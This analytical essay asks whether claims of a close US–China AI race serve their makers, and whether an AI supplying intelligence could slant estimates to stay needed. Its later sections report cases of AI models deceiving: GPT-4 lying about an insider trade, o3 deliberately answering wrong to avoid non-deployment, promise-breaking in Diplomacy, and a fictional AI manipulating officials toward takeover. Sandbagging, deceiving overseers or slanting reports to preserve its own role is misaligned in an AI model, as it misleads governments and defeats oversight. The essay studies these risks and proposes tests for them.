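The first statement comes from *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the H20 restriction led to a $5.5 billion charge for Nvidia, and that Huang expected the Chinese market to be worth about $50 billion within two or three years. *'Nanoseconds behind'* (Paul, 2025) covered the October remarks, which Huang made on a podcast. According to LexisNexis' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says China is going to win the AI race*, he made the November prediction to the Financial Times, then issued a statement the same day that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that America had to win by racing ahead. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* (Combs, 2025) links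 that statement to the failed attempt to sell Blackwell.

Nobody can check a lead of nanoseconds, and the phrase referred to chips in October but to AI in general in November. As a claim about individual chips, it looks weak even a year later. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared an upcoming chip from China's Huawei with Nvidia's Rubin. The Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's figure for running AI models on Rubin is 50 quadrillion. China could make up some of the difference by using more chips.

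Nvidia's argument against export controls also doesn't follow from China's closeness alone. In the ceiling-price model, a neutral C that joins B harms A far more when the rivals are level than when A is well ahead. A government that believes China is nearly level should therefore worry more about Nvidia's chips going there. Huang answered that sales to China would spread American technology and influence, as Tom's Hardware reported, and that a ban would help Huawei. If he is right that China can soon make equally good chips, withholding Nvidia's would do little harm to Chinese developers and would lose Nvidia the business. OpenAI and Nvidia both told Washington that China was close, but OpenAI used this to support export controls and Nvidia used it to oppose them.

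### Requests that need an American lead

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His proposal therefore depends on a real American lead, because without one democracies could not slow down at all. Amodei also wrote that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible.

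People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would widen the lead enough to make a slowdown more comfortable. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a crackdown, since rivals can distill its models into cheaper competing products. Its interest in a slowdown is less obvious, although slowing down hurts a company less if its competitors do the same.

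Investors also like a large lead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting their superior capabilities while seeking trillion-dollar stock market valuations. A company can honestly tell investors that it is ahead and the government that its lead is shrinking, but each audience hears the half of the story more likely to persuade it to pay. Political campaigns gain in a similar way by telling donors and undecided voters different things.

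Chinese developers also have reasons to seem close. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two of Anthropic's newest models. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that January, and its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July. If OpenAI and Z.ai both say the gap is small, their agreement is weak evidence, just as Khrushchev's boasts did not confirm the American Air Force's estimates.

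### What the independent tests cover

CAISI sells neither models nor chips, but it is not a complete outsider because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which licenses chip exports. A finding that China is far behind could help the department defend its export controls. In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its later results have been less favourable to the American side. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and that it cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

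CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates these values from the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looks for the earlier American model with similar ability, which for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, released about eight months before it.

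CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach two months later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. It compares open models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers control. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison in May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks.

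| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, all fields | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026, hacking only | Two leading open models and the best closed ones | 4–7 months |
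| Epoch AI, May 2026, combined index | Best open models and best closed ones | 4 months on average |

These figures support the first half of OpenAI's claim if a lead of several months counts as "not wide". It is harder to judge whether the lead is narrowing, as OpenAI also claims. UK AISI found that open models were catching up from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average gap of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap widened slightly after October 2025. Both findings can be right, since open models may have improved relative to closed ones in hacking while falling slightly further behind overall.

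### Why the figures disagree

The gap between open and closed models has been similar to the gap between China and America because China's best-known models are open and America's best are closed. But if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, their open models would make China look further behind than it was. If an American company released the best open model, the open–closed gap could shrink without any progress in China. Both have begun to happen on a small scale. By November 2026 Alibaba had released the larger Qwen 4 as a closed model, and a small American open model had matched one of Alibaba's.

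The choice of tests also affects the estimated gap. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was only about two months behind the best American models, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI chose its main tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. Choosing the tests in advance works like a committed reporting rule, because CAISI could not then pick the ones that gave the result it wanted. DeepSeek could report true scores and still give a misleading impression, just as a campaign can by quoting only its worst poll.

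In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. In a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Easy tests make models look closer because both get nearly everything right. The wording of a question can also change scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

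How close Kimi K3, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026, looks to the strongest American models depends on the test. That month it ranked third in the world in the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's general index. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the strongest American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of another kind, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary and relied on few benchmarks.

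A later private test gave the opposite impression. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli company, ran seven models inside its own system for finding weaknesses in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted weaknesses, more than any of the five American models. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 found 86%, the same as the best American model. The test included no model from Anthropic, and finding weaknesses in small web applications is different from attacking a network from start to finish.

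The figures also go out of date quickly. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking. In early October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, another set of tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below the best American model's 65. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, so the difference between 3% and 28% is partly real change and partly a result of how the models were measured.

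A lag in months can hide a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) dates each open model by the first closed model to reach its score. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach that score.

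Some claims that China is close in AI are about its engineers, electricity and data rather than its models. Qian argues that people who expect China to win often point to these advantages, which OpenAI's letter also lists. She answers that of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Chinese and American developers also train largely on the same internet text. Qian has a position to defend, since she argues against using China as a reason to reject any slowdown, but the measured lags are consistent with her position.

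### What closeness does to the racers

If a false report of a close race made developers less careful, it could do more harm than wasting public money. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

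When two teams know both skill levels and consider defeat as bad as disaster, the leader does only as much safety work as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.7, its safety level is 0.7 and the risk of disaster is 30%. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 90%, so a supplier that convinced a team leading by 0.7 that its lead was only 0.1 would triple the risk.

A leader can also make the opposite error and overestimate its lead. If it is 0.1 ahead but believes it is 0.7 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.7. A rival that knows this can win with a level just below 0.6, so the risk of disaster is about 40% instead of 90%. But the leader loses the race, and it considers losing just as bad as a disaster. It therefore has a strong reason to listen to warnings that its rival is close, even if following them makes everyone less safe.

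Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both skills, the risk averages 67%. Knowing the skills makes the race safer only if one team leads by more than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of cases.

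Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have examined when such information raises or lowers the danger. In the two-team example, the risk depends heavily on how much luck affects who wins. Without luck, two equally skilled teams face a 100% risk. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, they choose a safety level of 0.63, which reduces the risk to 37%. If the standard deviation is 0.8 or more, they do all the safety work they can. News that a rival is close is therefore most dangerous when people also believe that a small lead will decide the race.

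Amodei's condition for slowing down follows the same logic as the leader's choice in this model, because in both, the size of the lead limits how cautious the leader can be. But the model treats each team as a single decision-maker, while America's leading developers are competing with each other as well as with China. The American models that pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place came from four companies. Even if America as a whole were eight months ahead, none of these companies could safely assume it had eight months to spare.

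### Whether the claims changed policy

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. It said federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but also said Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. In October, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased that the plan recognised how much the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

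It is impossible to isolate the effect of one letter. The White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, and Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission it reviewed. President Trump had made American dominance in AI official policy in January, two months before OpenAI sent its letter, and OpenAI quoted his order at the top. The company may have chosen an argument the government already believed.

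Nvidia's record gives even less reason to credit the claim with influencing policy. The Commerce Department had apparently begun to license H20 sales by the time of the October reports, but the administration still refused to allow Blackwell exports the following month. In 2026 it tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Huang said throughout 2025 that China was close, so the claim alone cannot explain why Nvidia got permission to export the H20 but not Blackwell chips.

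OpenAI's claim was broadly accurate about the size of the lead, so the company's interest in making it does not show that it deceived anyone. A researcher would need something like an internal estimate that put China much further behind than OpenAI was telling Washington to show deception. Showing that the claim worked would also require evidence that it changed officials' estimates and that they would otherwise have decided differently.

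## Whether an AI that supplies intelligence could make a contest look closer

OpenAI and Nvidia made their claims about China in public, where independent evaluators could test them. An AI system that helps write a government's intelligence reports would describe a contest in private, perhaps to people who have no other estimate. If its answers made the rivals look more evenly matched than they are, the government might pay too much for weapons, for an ally, or for the system itself.

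An AI that supplies intelligence could make a contest look closer only if four conditions hold. Decision-makers must rely on its assessment of the balance between the rivals, and that assessment must be able to change the minds of people who already know the subject. Its answers must also be biased towards showing a close contest, either because the system pursues its own continued use or for some more ordinary reason. Finally, checks must fail to catch the bias. Governments do use AI in intelligence work, and AI can persuade people, but there is very little evidence that a system would link its continued use to a close contest.

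### What governments already use AI for

Martin writes in *ai and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, that decision-makers delegate both their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. A government that delegated both to one AI system would have little left to compare the system's reports with.

American intelligence bodies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video, according to a US Government Accountability Office review summarised in Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). The Pentagon also uses the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines data from many sources. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Replacing several systems with one saves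 effort, but it may also remove chances to notice that two systems disagree.

AI has also begun to do some of the analysis. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) states that no humans were involved in writing the report, but does not give its subject. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis expects AI tools to help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but not to think for the analysts. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

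During the American war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. A researcher on military law warned in Fortune (2026) that AI was recommending targets faster, in some ways, than people can think. At Transcom, the command that moves American troops and cargo, an AI tool summarized the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, work that used to occupy four to five people for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* cautions that this account rests on one official's interview with one outlet.

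Military and intelligence use of AI will probably keep growing. The Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The CIA's director told DiMolfetta that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (*CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

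But a count of users reveals little about how much anyone trusts the answers, and finding a missile launcher is a different task from judging who would win a war. Simulated battles come closest to estimating the balance between rivals. None of these reports shows a leader accepting an AI's view of which rival is stronger, so that kind of reliance is plausible but undocumented.

### How far AI can move people who know the subject

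*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

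The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points more than the non-political chat did. The table shows how human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
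| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved only slightly. The AI lost all of its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

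The difference seems to come from the number of claims each AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one made 12, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor judges of truth, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

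In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the comparison group did, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Two findings suggest weaker effects on a government. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. That fading would not help a government that must decide this week, but it might help one that takes years to plan a fleet, unless the system kept repeating its message.

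The subjects were paid survey participants giving opinions about policy, not analysts estimating an enemy's strength. Points on an opinion scale are not probabilities, so they can be only roughly compared with the estimates of the earlier buyer, who bought only if the chance of a close contest rose from 30% to 60%. A shift of 13 points would raise that buyer's estimate to 43%, which is too low for a sale. The government that orders ships whenever the risk of a shortage is above 5% would need much less persuading.

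An AI that supplies intelligence could make a contest look closer by choosing which true facts to report. It may not need to win an argument, since its readers usually come for information they don't have. Suppose 100 equally informative facts bear on a contest, 70 favouring A and 30 favouring B. A summary with ten of each is accurate but makes the rivals look evenly matched. A reader who checks those 20 facts will find no errors, and must look at the other 80 to see the slant.

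### Whether a system would protect its own role

To deliberately exaggerate how close a contest is, an AI would have to act as though its continued use mattered, recognise that its continued use depends on how close the contest looks, and change its report accordingly. Experiments offer some evidence on the first and last steps.

In an early example from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to make money. GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and often gave its manager a false reason for the trade. It misreported to reach a goal rather than to keep its job.

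*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model found documents indicating that a high score in chemistry would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model planned to answer some questions wrong, and it then did so. It had connected its answers to its own future use, and creating a false impression of parity would require the same kind of connection. But the documents nearly stated the connection for o3. An intelligence system would have to infer that its customer would lose interest once a rival looked weak, and that may not be true.

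In the same study, special training cut o3's rate of covert misbehaviour across many tests from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers warned that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, an American AI with its own goals advises the government and uses the race with China to persuade officials to deploy it more widely. Its real aim is an arms build-up that will give it enough physical power to take over. China's AI has much the same plan, and the two AIs eventually strike a deal against the interests of both countries.

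The scenario is fictional, so it cannot show how likely any of that is. It also does not involve false parity, because the Chinese project really is only about two months behind. The AI exploits that fact, and a system that can frighten officials with accurate news does not need to invent a close race.

### Diplomacy, persuasion games and simulated crises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they can lie and break promises. A player caught between two larger blocs can be a swing player, much as Italy was.

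In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. Four models each played France in eight games and broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They most often broke promises to support another player's units or join an attack. Other models judged which promises were broken, and these judges agreed only moderately in a check of 50 messages. Some broken promises may also reflect bad play, since the models playing often ordered illegal moves.

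The same study put a model in charge of Turkey when every other power was hostile to it. The researchers told the model that it was "in a central position from which to broker power" and had to improve its relations with the others. In one version, they also told it to lie. Lying worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but it succeeded only about 11% of the time, and the listeners were all copies of one small model. Turkey's position is close to that of a swing player, but the experiment measured whether the other powers became friendlier, not whether Turkey told them they were evenly matched, and the model lied because it was told to.

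An earlier Diplomacy test was more reassuring. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which used models such as OpenAI's o1, more than 98% of negotiation messages matched the sender's stated objectives, and the models mostly proposed deals that would benefit both sides. Those models may have been more honest or just less skilled, since o1 played worse when it was allowed to negotiate. Matching a stated objective is also easier than keeping a promise once circumstances change.

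Persuasion games are closer to this question because the sender tries to change what the listener believes about the world. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) studies models in games based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, with a small Llama model as the listener in every experiment. It notes that earlier research on language models had rarely explored such games. *Information Bargaining* (2025) applies the distinction between cheap talk and a committed signalling rule to this setting. Neither paper studies a sender like the supplier considered here, whose own future depends on two other parties looking evenly matched.

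In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action. The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate, although they had not been instructed to deceive. This is an example of Fearon's problem of misrepresented resolve. But the experiment had no third party, and the models announced what they intended to do rather than how strong the two powers were.

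These studies show that models can deceive in a game when deception helps them win, but none tests whether a model will exaggerate how close a contest is in order to remain pivotal.

### A slant that nobody intends

An AI system could make a contest look closer without any aim of its own, for example by flattering its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to agree with users. If an analyst already suspects that a rival is catching up and asks such a model to review the evidence, the model may agree and supply more arguments for that suspicion.

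Flattery doesn't always make a contest look closer, though. A general who expects victory would hear that he is right. If his opponent heard the same from another flattering system, both would expect to win, which is more dangerous than both believing they are evenly matched.

An AI's habit of reporting the worst case is more likely to make a weaker rival look evenly matched. Suppose the evidence suggests that A leads by 2 units of strength, with a standard deviation of 1. A system trained mainly to avoid missing threats might report the lead that A can be 95% sure of having, which is only about 0.36. That figure isn't false, but if A mistakes it for the best estimate, its ceiling price for a swing player's help rises to about 36 points. The price would be 10.6 if A knew both the best estimate and how uncertain it was.

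Some research suggests that models lean towards seeing conflict. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models acted much more aggressively than national security experts in a US–China crisis, and another from that year in which several models tended to escalate. Duffy and colleagues found that nearly all their models rated their relations with other players as worse when they held more territory. A strong government using such a model might get reports that everyone is turning against it. The lower ratings could be a bias, or an accurate reading of a game in which players often gang up on the leader.

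Training that rewards continued use could also make a contest look closer. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. In the Florida fundraising test, a program that kept whichever email brought in more money would have kept the one that said the Democrat was losing. A program that made the same choice about thousands of messages could end up describing candidates as narrowly behind in most races, even if it contained no rule about closeness.

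An intelligence system could similarly learn to give more alarming answers if analysts returned more often after receiving them and its developer used return visits to decide which version to keep. The accounts of military use above don't show whether developers train systems for intelligence agencies on such data.

The vendor, like the companies that lobby Washington about China, can also gain when its customer feels threatened. It controls the model's training and often its standing instructions, so it could introduce a slant with a simple default instruction to emphasise the enemy's strengths. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if listeners can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems. A buyer therefore has to consider the vendor's motive even if the system has none.

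### One model for both rivals, or one for each

If both rivals used the same model, a bias towards overstating how evenly matched they are would work like a public report, and A would be worse off. If the model adapted its answers to each user, the answers would work like separate messages and could lead to war. The rivals could discover this only by comparing the answers they received, which neither would be eager to do.

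A company that supplied AI to both sides could have leverage even if every answer its AI gave were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a persuasion contest use the best AI, its supplier may gain power, since it can decide what positions its models will argue for. In a military contest, a similar supplier could threaten to cut off one side. Like any other swing player, it would then have a motive to make the rivals look evenly matched. The threat would be much weaker if the rivals had downloaded an open model, because its developer could not take it back.

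Two hostile powers are more likely to use separate systems, and these could produce a shared error without any coordination. If both systems' assessments show B nearly level with A, both governments will believe they are evenly matched. Each vendor may prefer to go further and tell its own government that the rival is slightly ahead. Suppose each rival believes it has a 45% chance of winning stakes worth 100 points, and each would lose 5 points by fighting. Each would accept a settlement of 40 points, so the bargaining range is 20 points wide, instead of 10 when both expect even odds. War becomes less likely, but believing it is behind also gives each government a reason to buy more arms and, if the two are racing to build AI, to spend less time on safety.

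### Whether checking would find the slant

There are too few real contests to reveal a modest slant in a system's estimates. If a system estimates a 50% chance whenever the true chance is 60%, a buyer would need about 150 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with an ordinary statistical test. If the true chance is 84%, the buyer would need only about a dozen, but no government fights that many comparable wars while one model is in use.

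It could check the system on other questions instead. A system that helps to run a war makes many small forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, such as whether a convoy will move or an airfield will reopen. A poor record on these would be a useful warning, but a good record would be less reassuring, because a slant might affect only the estimate of the overall balance, which influences the budget and is the hardest to check.

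*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a more direct way to detect deception in Diplomacy. It compares the moves a player proposes in a message with the moves predicted by CICERO, a Diplomacy-playing system built by Meta. A mismatch may be a sign of deception. An intelligence report could be checked in a similar way, by making a separate estimate of the odds from the same evidence and comparing it with the odds in the report. This check would only be as good as the separate estimate, and would miss any error that both methods shared.

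The Cipher Brief notes that agencies still have to decide how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, and how much confidence to place in it. Ellis's plan to have AI compare drafts with the CIA's standards could catch careless wording and missing sources, but it would be a poor safeguard against a slant if the same model wrote and checked the draft.

### Why AI may make false parity harder

There is a serious argument that AI will protect rivals from this kind of mistake, partly by helping them verify each other's forces. AI can search many more satellite images than the missile analysts of 1961 could, and keep searching them, so a government could learn sooner that a feared build-up had not happened. AI would also be well suited to watching shipyards for months, the tedious work the Admiralty needed in 1909.

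This argument is stronger for ships and missiles than for AI itself. Satellites can find a large data centre and help analysts estimate its computing power, but they can't show what software runs inside. A contest in AI may therefore remain hard to measure even as other contests become easier to measure.

A government can also ask several models. Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" restrict it, and wanted to use several vendors. He was concerned with freedom of action, but using several vendors also helps guard against slant. If one system out of three exaggerates an enemy's strength, the middle estimate will barely move. The protection is weaker if all three systems learned from similar material or serve the same anxious customer. As with any competing suppliers, agreement among the vendors proves little if they all profit from a close contest.

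A government can also test an AI model by giving it a thousand invented contests with known odds, measuring how often it rates a lopsided one as close, and correcting for the error. Nobody could have tested Sonnino this way. The test gives the buyer something like the committed reporting rule that a human supplier finds hard to offer, as long as the vendor doesn't change the model afterwards and the model behaves the same way when the contest is real.

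The system's own incentives may also favour honesty. Unlike a state bargaining over its entry into a major war, an AI system answers questions every day, and one discovered lie could end all its future use. Its usefulness also has little to do with parity, since a commander needs to know about fuel, weather and enemy movements whether or not he is far ahead. Olson reports that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude only hours before the strikes on Iran, and that removing it would take months because it was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems. Claude stayed in use because it was hard to replace, and a system could remain needed for that reason without making any claim about the enemy's strength.

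An AI strong enough to overturn a clear lead, like any third party that strong, gains little from lying about the balance between the rivals. Making them look evenly matched would suit an AI of middling importance, one that helps whichever side has it but whose help would not be enough on its own for the weaker side to win.

Together, these points suggest that an AI is unlikely to deliberately make two rivals seem more evenly matched than they are. They are much weaker evidence against an unintended slant, because a system that exaggerates out of caution or flattery isn't weighing its reputation, and several vendors may train the same habits into their models.

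### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test fairly easily whether a model deliberately makes a contest look closer. They would invent contests in which they know A's true chance of winning, write a file of evidence for each, and ask a model for the odds. They would give the model each file several times, changing only a note about the model's own future.

| Version | What the note says about later use | Expected answer if the model protects its role |
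|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The model will stay in use whatever it reports | Its ordinary estimate |
| Close | The model will stay in use only if commanders think the contest is close | Nearer to 50% |
| Lopsided | The model will stay in use only if commanders think the contest is one-sided | Further from 50% |
| Other system | An unrelated system will stay in use only if commanders think the contest is close | Its ordinary estimate |

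A cautious model might give an estimate of 80% when the truth is 90%, but it would do so in every version, so caution would not be mistaken for self-interest when the versions are compared. A model that drifted towards 50% merely because the note mentioned a close contest would probably do the same in the lopsided version, whereas a model protecting its role should move away from 50% there. If the model also shifted its answer for the other system's sake, it might be trying to please the people who wrote the note.

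Small effects would matter. If A's true chance is 97.7%, an answer 2 points lower implies a lead of about 1.7 instead of 2, which raises the ceiling price from 6.1 points to 9.8. If a model's answers to similar files vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the researchers would need about 400 answers per version to have a good chance of detecting a shift that small. That many answers is affordable, since Duffy and colleagues could replay a single moment of a Diplomacy game 120 times for less than $10.

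The experiment could also look for an unintended slant. The researchers could drop the notes and have an officer of A, an officer of B and a neutral observer each ask about the same file. A flattering model would give each officer better odds for his own side. They could also ask for a best estimate in one version and a warning of possible dangers in another, to see whether the odds stayed accurate when the model was asked for a warning. They could then have the model write a summary instead of giving a number, and ask readers to estimate the odds from it. This would catch a slant even if every fact in the summary were true.

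A shift towards 50% in the close version would show that a model can connect its future with the perceived balance, and act on that connection, when the note spells it out. The researchers would then need to remove the note and see whether the shift remained when the model had to work out from ordinary office documents that its users lose interest in one-sided contests. If the shift disappeared, the danger would lie mainly in systems whose owners had told them what keeps them in use. No shift in either test would be reassuring for that model under those conditions, but a model that recognised the files as invented might answer differently about a real war.
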